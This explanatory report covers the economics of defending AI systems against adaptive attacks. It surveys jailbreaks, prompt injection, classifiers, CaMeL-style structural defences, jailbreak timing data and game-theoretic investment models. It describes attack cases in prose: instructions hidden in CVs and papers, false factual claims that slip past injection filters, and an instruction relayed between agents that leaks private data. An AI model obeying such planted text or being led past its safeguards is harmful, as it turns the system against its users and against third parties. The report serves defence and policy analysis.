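# Underinvestment in defences against adaptive attacks on AI systems

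## What are adaptive attacks, and what would underinvestment in defences mean?

In an adaptive attack on an AI system, the attacker studies the system's defences and changes method to defeat them. The targets are mostly large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents built on them, which read email, browse the web and operate software for users. Developers train these systems to decline some requests and add filters and monitoring. Attackers look for ways around these defences, developers fix the weaknesses they find, and attackers look again. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes an early example in which users shared tricks for getting ChatGPT to drop its restrictions, OpenAI patched many of them, and new variants kept appearing.

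A developer pays for a defence before attackers respond to it, so the defence can lose value after the money is spent. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI in cybersecurity, calls this loss the adversarial discount. It is the fall in what a unit of defensive spending achieves as attackers adapt, and can be expressed as the share of a defence's effectiveness that disappears. According to the paper, the effect is older than AI, but AI makes adaptation much cheaper. A developer that expects the loss might reasonably spend less on defence. An article on the law and security site Lawfare goes further, saying that leading AI firms "continue to underinvest in safety". Whether that is true of defences against adaptive attackers depends on who bears the harm, who pays for the defence, and what counts as too little.

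### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help that its safeguards exist to block. Suppose a school offers its pupils an AI maths tutor that gives hints but never final answers. A pupil types that she is the teacher and needs an answer key for marking, and the tutor prints the solutions. The harm here is minor, but in serious cases, too, the user is working against the people who designed the system.

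In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, and these turn the system against the user's interests. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does so. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a real case from 2025, in which a researcher found hidden prompts, such as demands for a positive review, in 18 papers on a preprint site, though it is unclear how well they worked.

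Prompt injection works because the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the language model as one stream of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, which programmers can prevent by fixing a boundary between commands and data. Language models have no such boundary, and he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection in the same way.

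People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, as Willison (2024) complained, but the distinction matters for incentives because the two attacks usually harm different people. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that jailbreaks usually concern publicly harmful content, while injections aim to harm specific users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files. When someone jailbreaks a model for help with a fraud, the victims may never have used the model. Takshashila's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which Anthropic disclosed that attackers had jailbroken its Claude models and used them in a cyberattack. Injections mostly harm the user or the firm that deployed the system, such as a recruiter who interviews the wrong person because of one. They can also harm outsiders, including the better candidates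 who lose an interview and strangers who receive emails from a hijacked agent.

Jailbreaks also differ in what they give the attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post on the return of one of its models after a suspension, separates minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that was probably harmless anyway, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and developers fear this kind most.

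### The main safeguards and who pays for them

The first defence is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests. The developer pays for the data, staff and computing. A firm that builds a product on the model can add its own training. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain and distinguishes safety training by the model's provider, which benefits every firm that uses the model, from a firm's own training, which benefits only that firm.

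Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they take extra computing. An early prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added about 20 per cent, according to AI Frontiers, and later versions added less. Classifiers also block some harmless requests. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic deliberately set them to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably benign, with a wider safety margin than at any earlier launch. It also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before release. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that, by its own figures, stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It acknowledged that ordinary coding and debugging now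 set off more false alarms.

Developers monitor for patterns of misuse over time so that they can close accounts. They pay for this monitoring on models they host, and enforcement can also hinder legitimate work by safety researchers. Firms that deploy the models need their own monitoring. David C recommends that they log inputs, outputs and the agent's tool use, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed attempts can give early warning.

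Limits on what an agent may do work differently, because they are implemented in ordinary software outside the model. David C commends the rule that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent reading email from strangers could not use tools that the firm would refuse a stranger. The deploying firm pays for the design work, and its users get a less capable agent. Such limits contain damage from the agent's actions, but as Rescorla points out, they do nothing against an injection that merely asks for a favourable review.

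Neither the company that makes an AI model nor the company that builds a product on it can fully defend that product alone. Fast Company Middle East gives the example of medical software built on a general-purpose model. The model's maker cannot foresee every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. Each has some reason to hope that the other will pay for defences.

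### Fixed tests, adaptive attackers and the cost to break

To learn how much protection its spending has bought, a developer has to attack its own system. The simplest method is to run a fixed set of known attacks against the defended model. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) distinguishes static attacks, which use fixed templates and take no account of the defence in place, from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes the result of each attempt and revises the next. The two can produce very different success rates. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection that let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95 per cent of adapted ones.

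Even in a fixed test, the share of prompts a filter blocks tells us little about the share of attacks defeated, because a prompt that gets past the filter must still produce a harmful response. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes this point and also reports that the AI system grading the responses declined to judge 240 of 8,003. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

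The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's budget. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allowed the attacker at most 10 rounds of queries, while the attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) evolved its attacks over hundreds. The same defence could pass the first test and fail the second. An attack may also fail only because it was a poor one. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attempt that mostly failed, but does not count this as evidence of robustness.

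Cost to break is the time, money and skill that an attacker spends before the first useful success. It can be low even when the success rate is low. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and an attacker makes 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. At a cent per attempt, that attack costs three dollars. If every failure risks a closed account, the same defence may hold quite well. Cost to break can also be high when the success rate is high. A defence that every determined team eventually beats has a success rate of 100 per cent against such teams, yet it may have raised the work from minutes to weeks and deterred everyone who could not spend that long. AI Frontiers gives both kinds of figure for Anthropic's classifiers. In automated tests they cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent, and in a public trial four participants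 got past all eight levels after five days.

For an economic question, the cost of breaking a defence is usually the more useful measure, because the harm a defence prevents depends on how many attackers give up. The strongest tests tend not to measure this cost. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and say they studied whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

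### What underinvestment means

The private return on a defence is what the party paying for it gains, net of cost. A developer, for example, might keep customers and avoid lawsuits. The social return is the net gain to everyone affected, including potential victims and users whose harmless requests a filter blocks. The two returns differ because of externalities, which are gains or losses that fall on someone other than the party making the decision. An extreme case is a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and which the supplier cannot stop anyone from enjoying. A published method for closing a weakness is a public good. The protection that strangers get when a developer makes its model useless to fraudsters is roughly one too, since the developer cannot charge them for it.

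*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models how widely firms choose to deploy AI and represents the externality as one number, *e*. If *p* is the probability of a breach and *L* is the loss to the firm, the firm considers only its own expected loss, *pL*, while society's expected loss is (1 + *e*)*pL*. When *e* is 4, outsiders bear four-fifths of the damage. A firm that ignores their share is acting rationally in its own interest, which is why the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) uses the term "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity.

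Underinvestment is spending below the level at which the next dollar would bring society one dollar of benefit. It depends on the benefit of the next dollar, not on total spending. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a developer can buy defence in steps of $1 million. The entries are the losses that each step prevents, in millions of dollars. The developer bears a fifth of all losses. In the last two columns, attackers adapt and reduce each step's effect by 40 per cent.

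| Step ($1m each) | Saved for society | Saved for the developer | Society, after adaptation | Developer, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Second | 6.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Third | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Without adaptation, the developer buys two steps, because the third would cost it $1 million and save it $0.6 million. Society would be best off with four steps. The third and fourth would together prevent $4.5 million of losses for $2 million, so the developer underinvests by two steps.

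Neither a broken defence nor a small budget proves underinvestment. After attackers adapt, the first step loses 40 per cent of its effect but still prevents losses worth six times its cost, and the developer buys it. If attackers removed 95 per cent of every step's effect, the first step would cost a million dollars and prevent only half a million in losses, so the right amount to spend, for both society and the developer, would be nothing. A large budget does not rule out underinvestment, since a developer can outspend all its rivals and still stop two steps short of the right amount.

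Spending can also be too high. A stricter classifier might harm its users more, by blocking their work, than it benefits anyone else. Defence can also push attackers towards a weaker target, which economists call displacement. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, show that when attackers choose whom to hit, displacement can lead the members of a network to invest more than is socially best. Whether investment is too high or too low also depends on the standard used. Tsoy finds that competing firms that build on a model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The model's provider may invest less than would maximise either that profit or market welfare, because its fees return only part of the value it creates. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday accidents but not catastrophic risks, so it cannot settle how much anyone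 should spend against determined attackers.

### Three claims that can come apart

The argument that adaptation causes underinvestment depends on three claims. The first is that defences lose value as attackers adapt. This is a technical claim that repeated testing can establish for each defence.

The second claim, that private returns fall as a result, can be false even when the first is true. The report from Amazon's researchers led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for nearly three weeks. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed nothing that weaker models could not do. Even so, the safeguard's failure made the next one very valuable to the company. This is a single episode, described by the company involved, and the pressure came from a government order rather than the market. It still shows that a developer's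 reward for improving a defence can rise while the defence becomes less effective.

The third claim, that spending is therefore too low, needs separate evidence, because adaptation can reduce a developer's returns and budget without causing underinvestment. If the developer in the table bore every loss itself, it would buy four steps without adaptation and three with it. There would be no underinvestment, because three steps is also what society would want. Underinvestment can also exist without adaptation. In the table's first columns, the shortfall of two steps comes entirely from losses that the developer does not bear. Adaptation halves the developer's spending in this example, from two steps to one, but the shortfall is still two steps, although the missing steps are now worth more. To attribute underinvestment to adaptation, one would have to show that the shortfall is larger with adaptation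 than without it, which a low budget or a long list of broken defences cannot show.

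## How long do defences hold once attackers adapt?

Tests of published defences strongly support the first claim, that defences lose value as attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences whose developers had mostly reported near-zero attack success. Their adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of these defences. They also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. Some of the 12 defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and the kinds of attack that beat them were the same as those that worked with no defence.

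These results do not show how long a defence would last. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded how much computing each break took, arguing that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. A developer might still pay for such a defence if most of the people it worries about would never spend a day's computing on an attack.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how success grows as attackers learn. Their 21 scenarios each give an AI model a job, such as answering support tickets, and something it must not do, such as reveal a referral code. A second model attacks the first, sees each reply and can try up to 15 times. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both parts, in 945 contests. When only the first attempt counted, attackers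 succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of contests. Over 15 rounds they succeeded in 7.9 per cent against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests stopped. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.)

Some of that increase could come just from making more attempts, so Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of tries but no record of them won none. In those scenarios, at least, nearly all the gain came from learning from earlier attempts.

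A small change to a defending model's instructions still gave some protection against attackers that could learn. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, attack success fell from 40.7 to 25.9 per cent. It fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but did not change in one where the model leaked a password. The benchmark is small, with five contests for most pairings in each scenario, and the defending models had no real tools to misuse. The attackers were AI models that sometimes refuse to attack, so skilled people might do better.

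### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models before and after release, and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts found one for both models, using about 10 minutes of expert time for the first and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The first jailbreak took so little time partly because the experts could apply one that was already public, whereas they had to develop a new one for the second model. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

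The comparison covers only requests for help with biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the Institute's testing team, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Two models are also too few to establish a trend for the industry.

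Still, the difference between the two models probably reflects what their developers spent on defence. The UK AI Security Institute compared a range of models' general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as monitoring during conversations, and to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. That spending helped even against adaptive attackers, who needed 40 times as long to get the same result.

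In spring 2026 the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. Davies had reported about 10 minutes for harms outside biology, so strong protection may have spread to cybersecurity, though the two figures come from different models and tests. They do not show that the time needed for the best-defended requests had kept growing at its earlier pace.

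### Work factor

In classical computer security, a system's work factor is the computing effort needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks. It argues that developers should try to make attacks require more computing effort than realistic attackers can manage, and should not expect perfect robustness.

They measure effort in computing operations, counting those used to write the attack, run the target model and judge the answer. Let *R*(*n*) be the share of harmful requests on which an attack has worked within *n* tries, and *C*(*n*) the average number of operations used per request by then. The work factor is *C*(*n*) at the first *n* for which *R*(*n*) reaches one half. The table gives their results, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

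| Model size (parameters) | Work factor, cheapest attack | Work factor, costliest attack | Success of cheapest attack within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 20.0 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 173.7 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 399.7 | 94% |

Success rates in the last column barely differ, yet the largest model takes nearly three times as much computing to break as the smallest. With the most compute-intensive attack, it takes 20 times as much. That larger ratio matters little because an attacker who can choose will use the attack that works with the least computing. A defence therefore makes attackers do more work only if it makes the easiest remaining attack harder. Safety training can also have mixed effects. A safety-trained version of another small model, Qwen3-4B, took somewhat more computing to break with two of the attacks, but the third attack now succeeded on half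 of the requests, which it had never done on the original model.

None of these attacks needs enough computing to deter anyone. With either of the two that need less, Ehghaghi and colleagues took at most an hour on one graphics processor to make up to ten attempts at each of 200 requests. However, they tested small models without classifiers, account checks or monitoring. Counting computing operations also leaves out human labour, which makes up most of the UK institute's figures. Money is a more natural unit for commercial models, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates an attacker's expected spending in dollars before finding a universal jailbreak.

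A defence can be worth building even if every persistent attacker eventually beats it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people would misuse a model if a jailbreak took 10 minutes, but only 20 would if it took 7 hours, and that each would do $100,000 of harm. A defence that raises the time from 10 minutes to 7 hours would deter 80 people and prevent $8 million of harm, even though the other 20 still get through. Society would therefore benefit from the defence if it cost $1 million.

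Willison (2025) rejects this kind of reasoning for prompt injection. People often tell him that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. He replies that the standard fix for SQL injection works every time when correctly applied, and that no database would be safe if it worked only 99 per cent of the time. How much an imperfect defence helps depends partly on who is attacking. In the example above, most would-be attackers give up. Someone who plants instructions in web pages or emails can try many versions against many agents with little effort or risk, and one success may be enough to steal a user's data. Against attackers that persistent, a defence with a small failure rate gives much less protection, and one that does not depend on recognising the attack becomes more attractive.

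### Recognising attacks and limiting what agents can do

Many defences against prompt injection try to recognise an attack in what the agent reads, or train the model to ignore it. These defences weaken because attackers can change the wording, or the kind of claim they make, until the text no longer looks like an attack. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways.

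In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the planted text does not look like an instruction. In one of their 90 cases, a buyer disputes a purchase and an agent must set the refund from the seller platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence can contain either an open request for $1,074.99 or a false statement that this is the authorised total. Under a defence that strips suspicious text, attacks that stated their goal openly succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time, while those that misstated the facts succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time. To get past the filter, an attacker only had to write something that resembled ordinary business correspondence.

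Other designs restrict what an agent can do, no matter what it reads. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, such as fetching some meeting notes, summarising them and sending the summary to a named colleague. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before each action. Instructions hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but they cannot add a step that sends the notes to a stranger, because the program was complete before any model read them.

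Rewording the attack does not alter the program, so this protection does not decay as a filter's does. However, it can prevent the system from completing much of its work. Zhang and colleagues ran CaMeL and six other defences on the same tasks with five language models. The table shows average results for CaMeL and four of the others.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
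|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each thing the agent reads | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT isolator | Removes text that looks like an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| ARGUS | Checks that trustworthy evidence supports each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Applies written rules to the agent's use of tools | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan first and checks where data came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

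CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but completed only about one task in seven. Few firms would buy an agent that fails so often, so the DRIFT isolator might be the better choice even though it let through five times as many attacks. Progent's limits on tools rarely blocked the attacks in this benchmark, because the attacks mostly used tools that the task needed and changed only a detail such as an amount.

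CaMeL's effect on task completion varies with the setting. These tasks were probably hard for it because the agent had to take many amounts and recipients from material it read along the way. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also found a large loss of completed tasks on a different set of attacks, where CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent but completed only 27.5 per cent of tasks. In tests on small language models, *CapLite* (2026) counted only 20 successful attacks on CaMeL out of 13,935, and matched its task completion with a simpler design at less than a fifth of the running cost. Peters-Gill and colleagues, however, describe the loss of completed tasks in earlier CaMeL evaluations as comparatively modest, and found that the loss from their own extension of CaMeL shrinks as the underlying models improve. If that continues, the loss from structural defences will keep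 shrinking, while filters will still have to be replaced.

In addition to the lost work, CaMeL raises running costs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, on 17 tasks for agents that operate a computer, CaMeL increased the text the models generated about 35-fold, largely because the planning model had to anticipate every screen it might encounter. Running all 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40, which is small for valuable work but large for routine tasks that a firm runs thousands of times a day.

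Structural defences also fail when their assumptions don't hold. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database that one of them read. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data. But when the coordinating agent included it in a message to the third, the third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. Their extension prevented this by keeping requests and data in separate channels between agents. Across their wider benchmark, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the extension. Implementation also affects how well a defence works. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a computer's command line and found no clear reduction in successful attacks,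 though it limits this finding to its own adaptation.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. He recommends prioritising fixed limits on what the system can do over trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### From laboratory breaks to deployed defences

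Laboratory attackers often have advantages that they would lack against a live product. Nasr and colleagues, for example, assumed in some settings that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and change the defence. Tests by Jain and colleagues suggest that watching helps, since attack success fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent when the defending model could see the earlier rounds (54 contests in each condition). When they replayed successful attacks, these worked again on the same model in 67 per cent of trials, but on a different model in only 12 per cent. An attacker may therefore have to start again after a developer replaces its model, although the study compared models from different companies, not successive versions of one.

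Real attackers have advantages too, since they can keep trying for months and there are many of them. Three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though they had three times as many contests. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects other dedicated attackers to do the same.

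Attackers can also share what they find, which may shorten a defence's life more than anything else. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the work factor for everyone else drops to the time it takes to copy it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates this with misuse attempts that begin at random times. Each attacker progresses at the slow rate the safeguards allow until the jailbreak becomes public. Afterwards, attackers keep their progress and continue at the faster rate of people using an unprotected model. The same seven-hour defence could prevent most of a year's harm or very little of it, depending on when a jailbreak spreads and how soon the developer closes it.

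The speed of repair greatly affects how much of the time a system is open to attack. Suppose attackers take *F* days to find a new universal jailbreak after each repair, and the developer takes *D* days to notice and close it. Over many rounds, the system is open for a share *D*/(*F* + *D*) of the time. If a skilled team needs one working day (about seven hours) and the repair takes a week, the system is open seven-eighths of the time. If finding a jailbreak takes 60 days and the repair takes two, it is open about 3 per cent of the time, though the same break in a laboratory could occur in either case.

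There is little public evidence on the value of *F* after a repair. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the UK institute broke GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying how well the final version held up. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation for the later GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Such repairs can remove a known jailbreak without making the next one much harder to find. These were expert testers working before launch, so their results do not measure how often criminals find a new jailbreak on a monitored service, or how long they can keep using it.

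## Does adaptation reduce what a developer gains from defending?

When attackers adapt, a developer gets less protection for its money. In several economic models of security, the developer responds by spending more, because a partly broken defence leaves more harm to prevent. It gives up only when attackers can destroy nearly all of the defence's effect. The gain from defending falls in some models but not in others, depending on what attackers do when they adapt and whether a defence can deter them.

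### Spending against a fixed threat

Much of the work on security budgets builds on a model of one firm facing a threat that never changes. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection. *L* is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability of success to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the firm's net gain is

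[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Each additional dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before, and the firm should stop when the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. For two families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of *vL*, the expected loss without protection. (The exact limit is one divided by the mathematical constant 2.718.)

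In the simplest case, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys, and the limit is 25 per cent. Suppose *L* is $400,000, α is 0.00001, and an attack on the unprotected firm would certainly succeed. The firm should spend $100,000, which halves the probability that an attack succeeds. If α were a quarter as large, even the first dollar would prevent only a dollar of loss, and the firm should spend nothing. If α were very large, a small sum would make the firm nearly safe. The firm should therefore spend the most when protection works moderately well.

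The second family describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very vulnerable. With the same *L* and α, the firm should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because protection would achieve too little. A developer whose model every persistent attacker can break might likewise decide that protection would achieve too little to justify spending on it.

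Gordon and Loeb's model has one period, one threat and no fixed costs. The firm cannot change the chance that somebody attacks, and the attacker never responds to what the firm does. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and leave open whether the 37 per cent limit holds for other breach functions. Later work relaxed one of their conditions and found that the best level of spending can approach the whole expected loss. The 37 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what an AI developer should spend against attackers who study its defences.

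### Attackers who respond

James Bono's *The Adversarial Discount* adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest. Let *d* be the developer's investment in defence, *a* the attacker's investment, and *q*₀ the probability of a breach when both are zero. The probability of a breach is then

*q* = *q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ*d*)]

Here *h* is the strength of the attack, which starts at 1 and rises with *a*, and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of defence, which falls as *a* rises. (Bono also multiplies δ by the quality of the defender's information, which is set to 1 here.)

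Some of an attacker's spending makes attacks stronger against any target, as when a fraudster uses a better model to write more convincing emails. The rest weakens a particular defence, as when an attacker learns what a filter fails to catch. That knowledge is useless against a system without the filter, so this second kind of spending helps the attacker only if the developer has built the defence.

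For this reason, more defence can at first lead to more attack. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to the attacker, *q*₀ is 0.5, and attack effort initially raises *h* and lowers δ at a rate of 0.5 per unit, with δ starting at 1. The attacker's first effort earns 12.5 per unit against an undefended system. It earns 16.7 against one unit of defence, because the attacker now also gains from wearing the defence down. It earns only 8.5 against eight units, because a defence that strong makes most effort futile.

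The effect of adaptation depends on how quickly defences erode. Bono finds that if they erode slowly, attackers give up once defence is moderately strong. If they erode at an intermediate speed, attackers' investment rises and then falls as defence grows. If they erode quickly, both sides keep spending heavily.

Bono compares the two sides with an arms race ratio, *R*. It is the increase in breach probability from one more unit of attack, divided by the decrease from one more unit of defence:

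*R* = *h*′(1 + δ*d*)/(*h*δ) + |δ′|*d*/δ

Here *h*′ and δ′ are the rates at which *h* and δ change as the attacker invests more. The first term measures the value of stronger attacks, and the second measures the value of erosion. With the numbers above, *R* is 0.5 when neither side has invested, so a unit of defence has twice the effect of a unit of attack. *R* is 8.5 when the defender has invested eight units and the attacker has invested none.

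Erosion accounts for only 4.0 of the 8.5. The other 4.5 is the first term, which has grown from 0.5 because each successive unit of defence achieves less than the last. That term would have grown in the same way if attackers had never eroded anything. A high *R* also doesn't mean a developer should stop, since the ratio leaves out what a breach would cost and what each side spends on its effort.

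Bono also proves that, under certain conditions, attack and defence settle at the same levels wherever they start. A developer that delayed would reach the same levels but suffer more breaches first. One condition is that a defence's effectiveness does not fall too quickly as attackers invest. If it does, there can be several stable outcomes, and an early lead might matter a great deal. Some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke may lose effectiveness that quickly.

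The number of places a developer must defend also matters. The same model may be used in a chatbot, a coding agent and thousands of outside products, while the team that studies warnings from them stays the same size. Under Bono's most pessimistic assumption, the starting value of *R* is ten times as high with ten places as with one if warnings from one place are useless at the others. If half of each warning's value carries over, *R* is only 1.8 times as high, and if all of it does, the number of places makes no difference. A developer can offset some of the attackers' advantage by connecting its own monitoring systems, but it can get warnings from other firms' systems only if those firms are willing to share them.

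### Spending can rise while the gain falls

Bono's formula can show how erosion affects a developer's budget. Suppose the baseline probability of a breach is 0.5, a breach costs the developer 100, and each unit of defence costs 1. Let *e* (which earlier stood for the externality) now be the share of the defence's effectiveness that survives adaptation, so that the adversarial discount is 1 − *e*. Assume that attack strength stays at its baseline and that *e* stays fixed whatever the developer spends.

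The breach probability is then 1/(2 + *ed*), and the developer wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, 100/(2 + *ed*) + *d*. The next unit of defence prevents a loss of 100*e*/(2 + *ed*)². Setting this equal to the unit's cost of 1 gives the best level of spending:

*d* = 10/√*e* − 2/*e*, or zero if that is negative

Without any defence, the expected loss would be 50. The net gain from defending is 50 minus the remaining loss and the spending.

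| Effectiveness retained (*e*) | Best spending | Breach probability | Remaining expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10% | 10 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 20% | 20 | 18 |
| 0.16 | 12.5 | 25% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.0625 | 8 | 40% | 40 | 2 |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 50% | 50 | 0 |

Adaptation always lowers the gain in this example. Above the cut-off of 0.04, the gain equals 2(5 − 1/√*e*)², which shrinks as *e* falls. Spending, however, rises by half before it collapses. When a defence retains a quarter of its effect, each unit of spending is less effective, but the remaining risk is much higher. At eight units of spending, the next unit would prevent 1.56 of expected loss when *e* is 0.25, compared with 1.00 when *e* is 1, so the developer spends more.

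This is Gordon and Loeb's simplest case in another form, with α equal to half of *e*. The peak of 12.5 is 25 per cent of the expected loss of 50, which is their limit. Adaptation has the same effect as reducing the protection each dollar buys, and whether that raises or lowers spending depends on how much protection a dollar bought before. In the earlier example with $1 million steps, adaptation reduced the budget because it cut the saving from every step by the same 40 per cent. Here, the early units prevent less, which leaves more for the later ones to prevent.

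A developer's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much it gains from defending. A developer that spends 8 may be gaining 32 from an intact defence, or 2 from one that attackers have almost destroyed. Its defences may also be getting worse while its budget grows.

*The Adversarial Discount* claims that a strategic attacker increases optimal investment. In this example, that holds only while attackers destroy less than about 94 per cent of the defence's effect. Beyond that, erosion lowers spending, and at 96 per cent the developer stops defending.

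The more the developer has to lose from a breach, the more of the defence's effect attackers must destroy before it stops defending. If a breach cost the developer 1,000 instead of 100, it would keep defending until attackers had destroyed 99.6 per cent of that effect. If a breach cost it only 20, because most of the harm fell on others, it would stop at 80 per cent.

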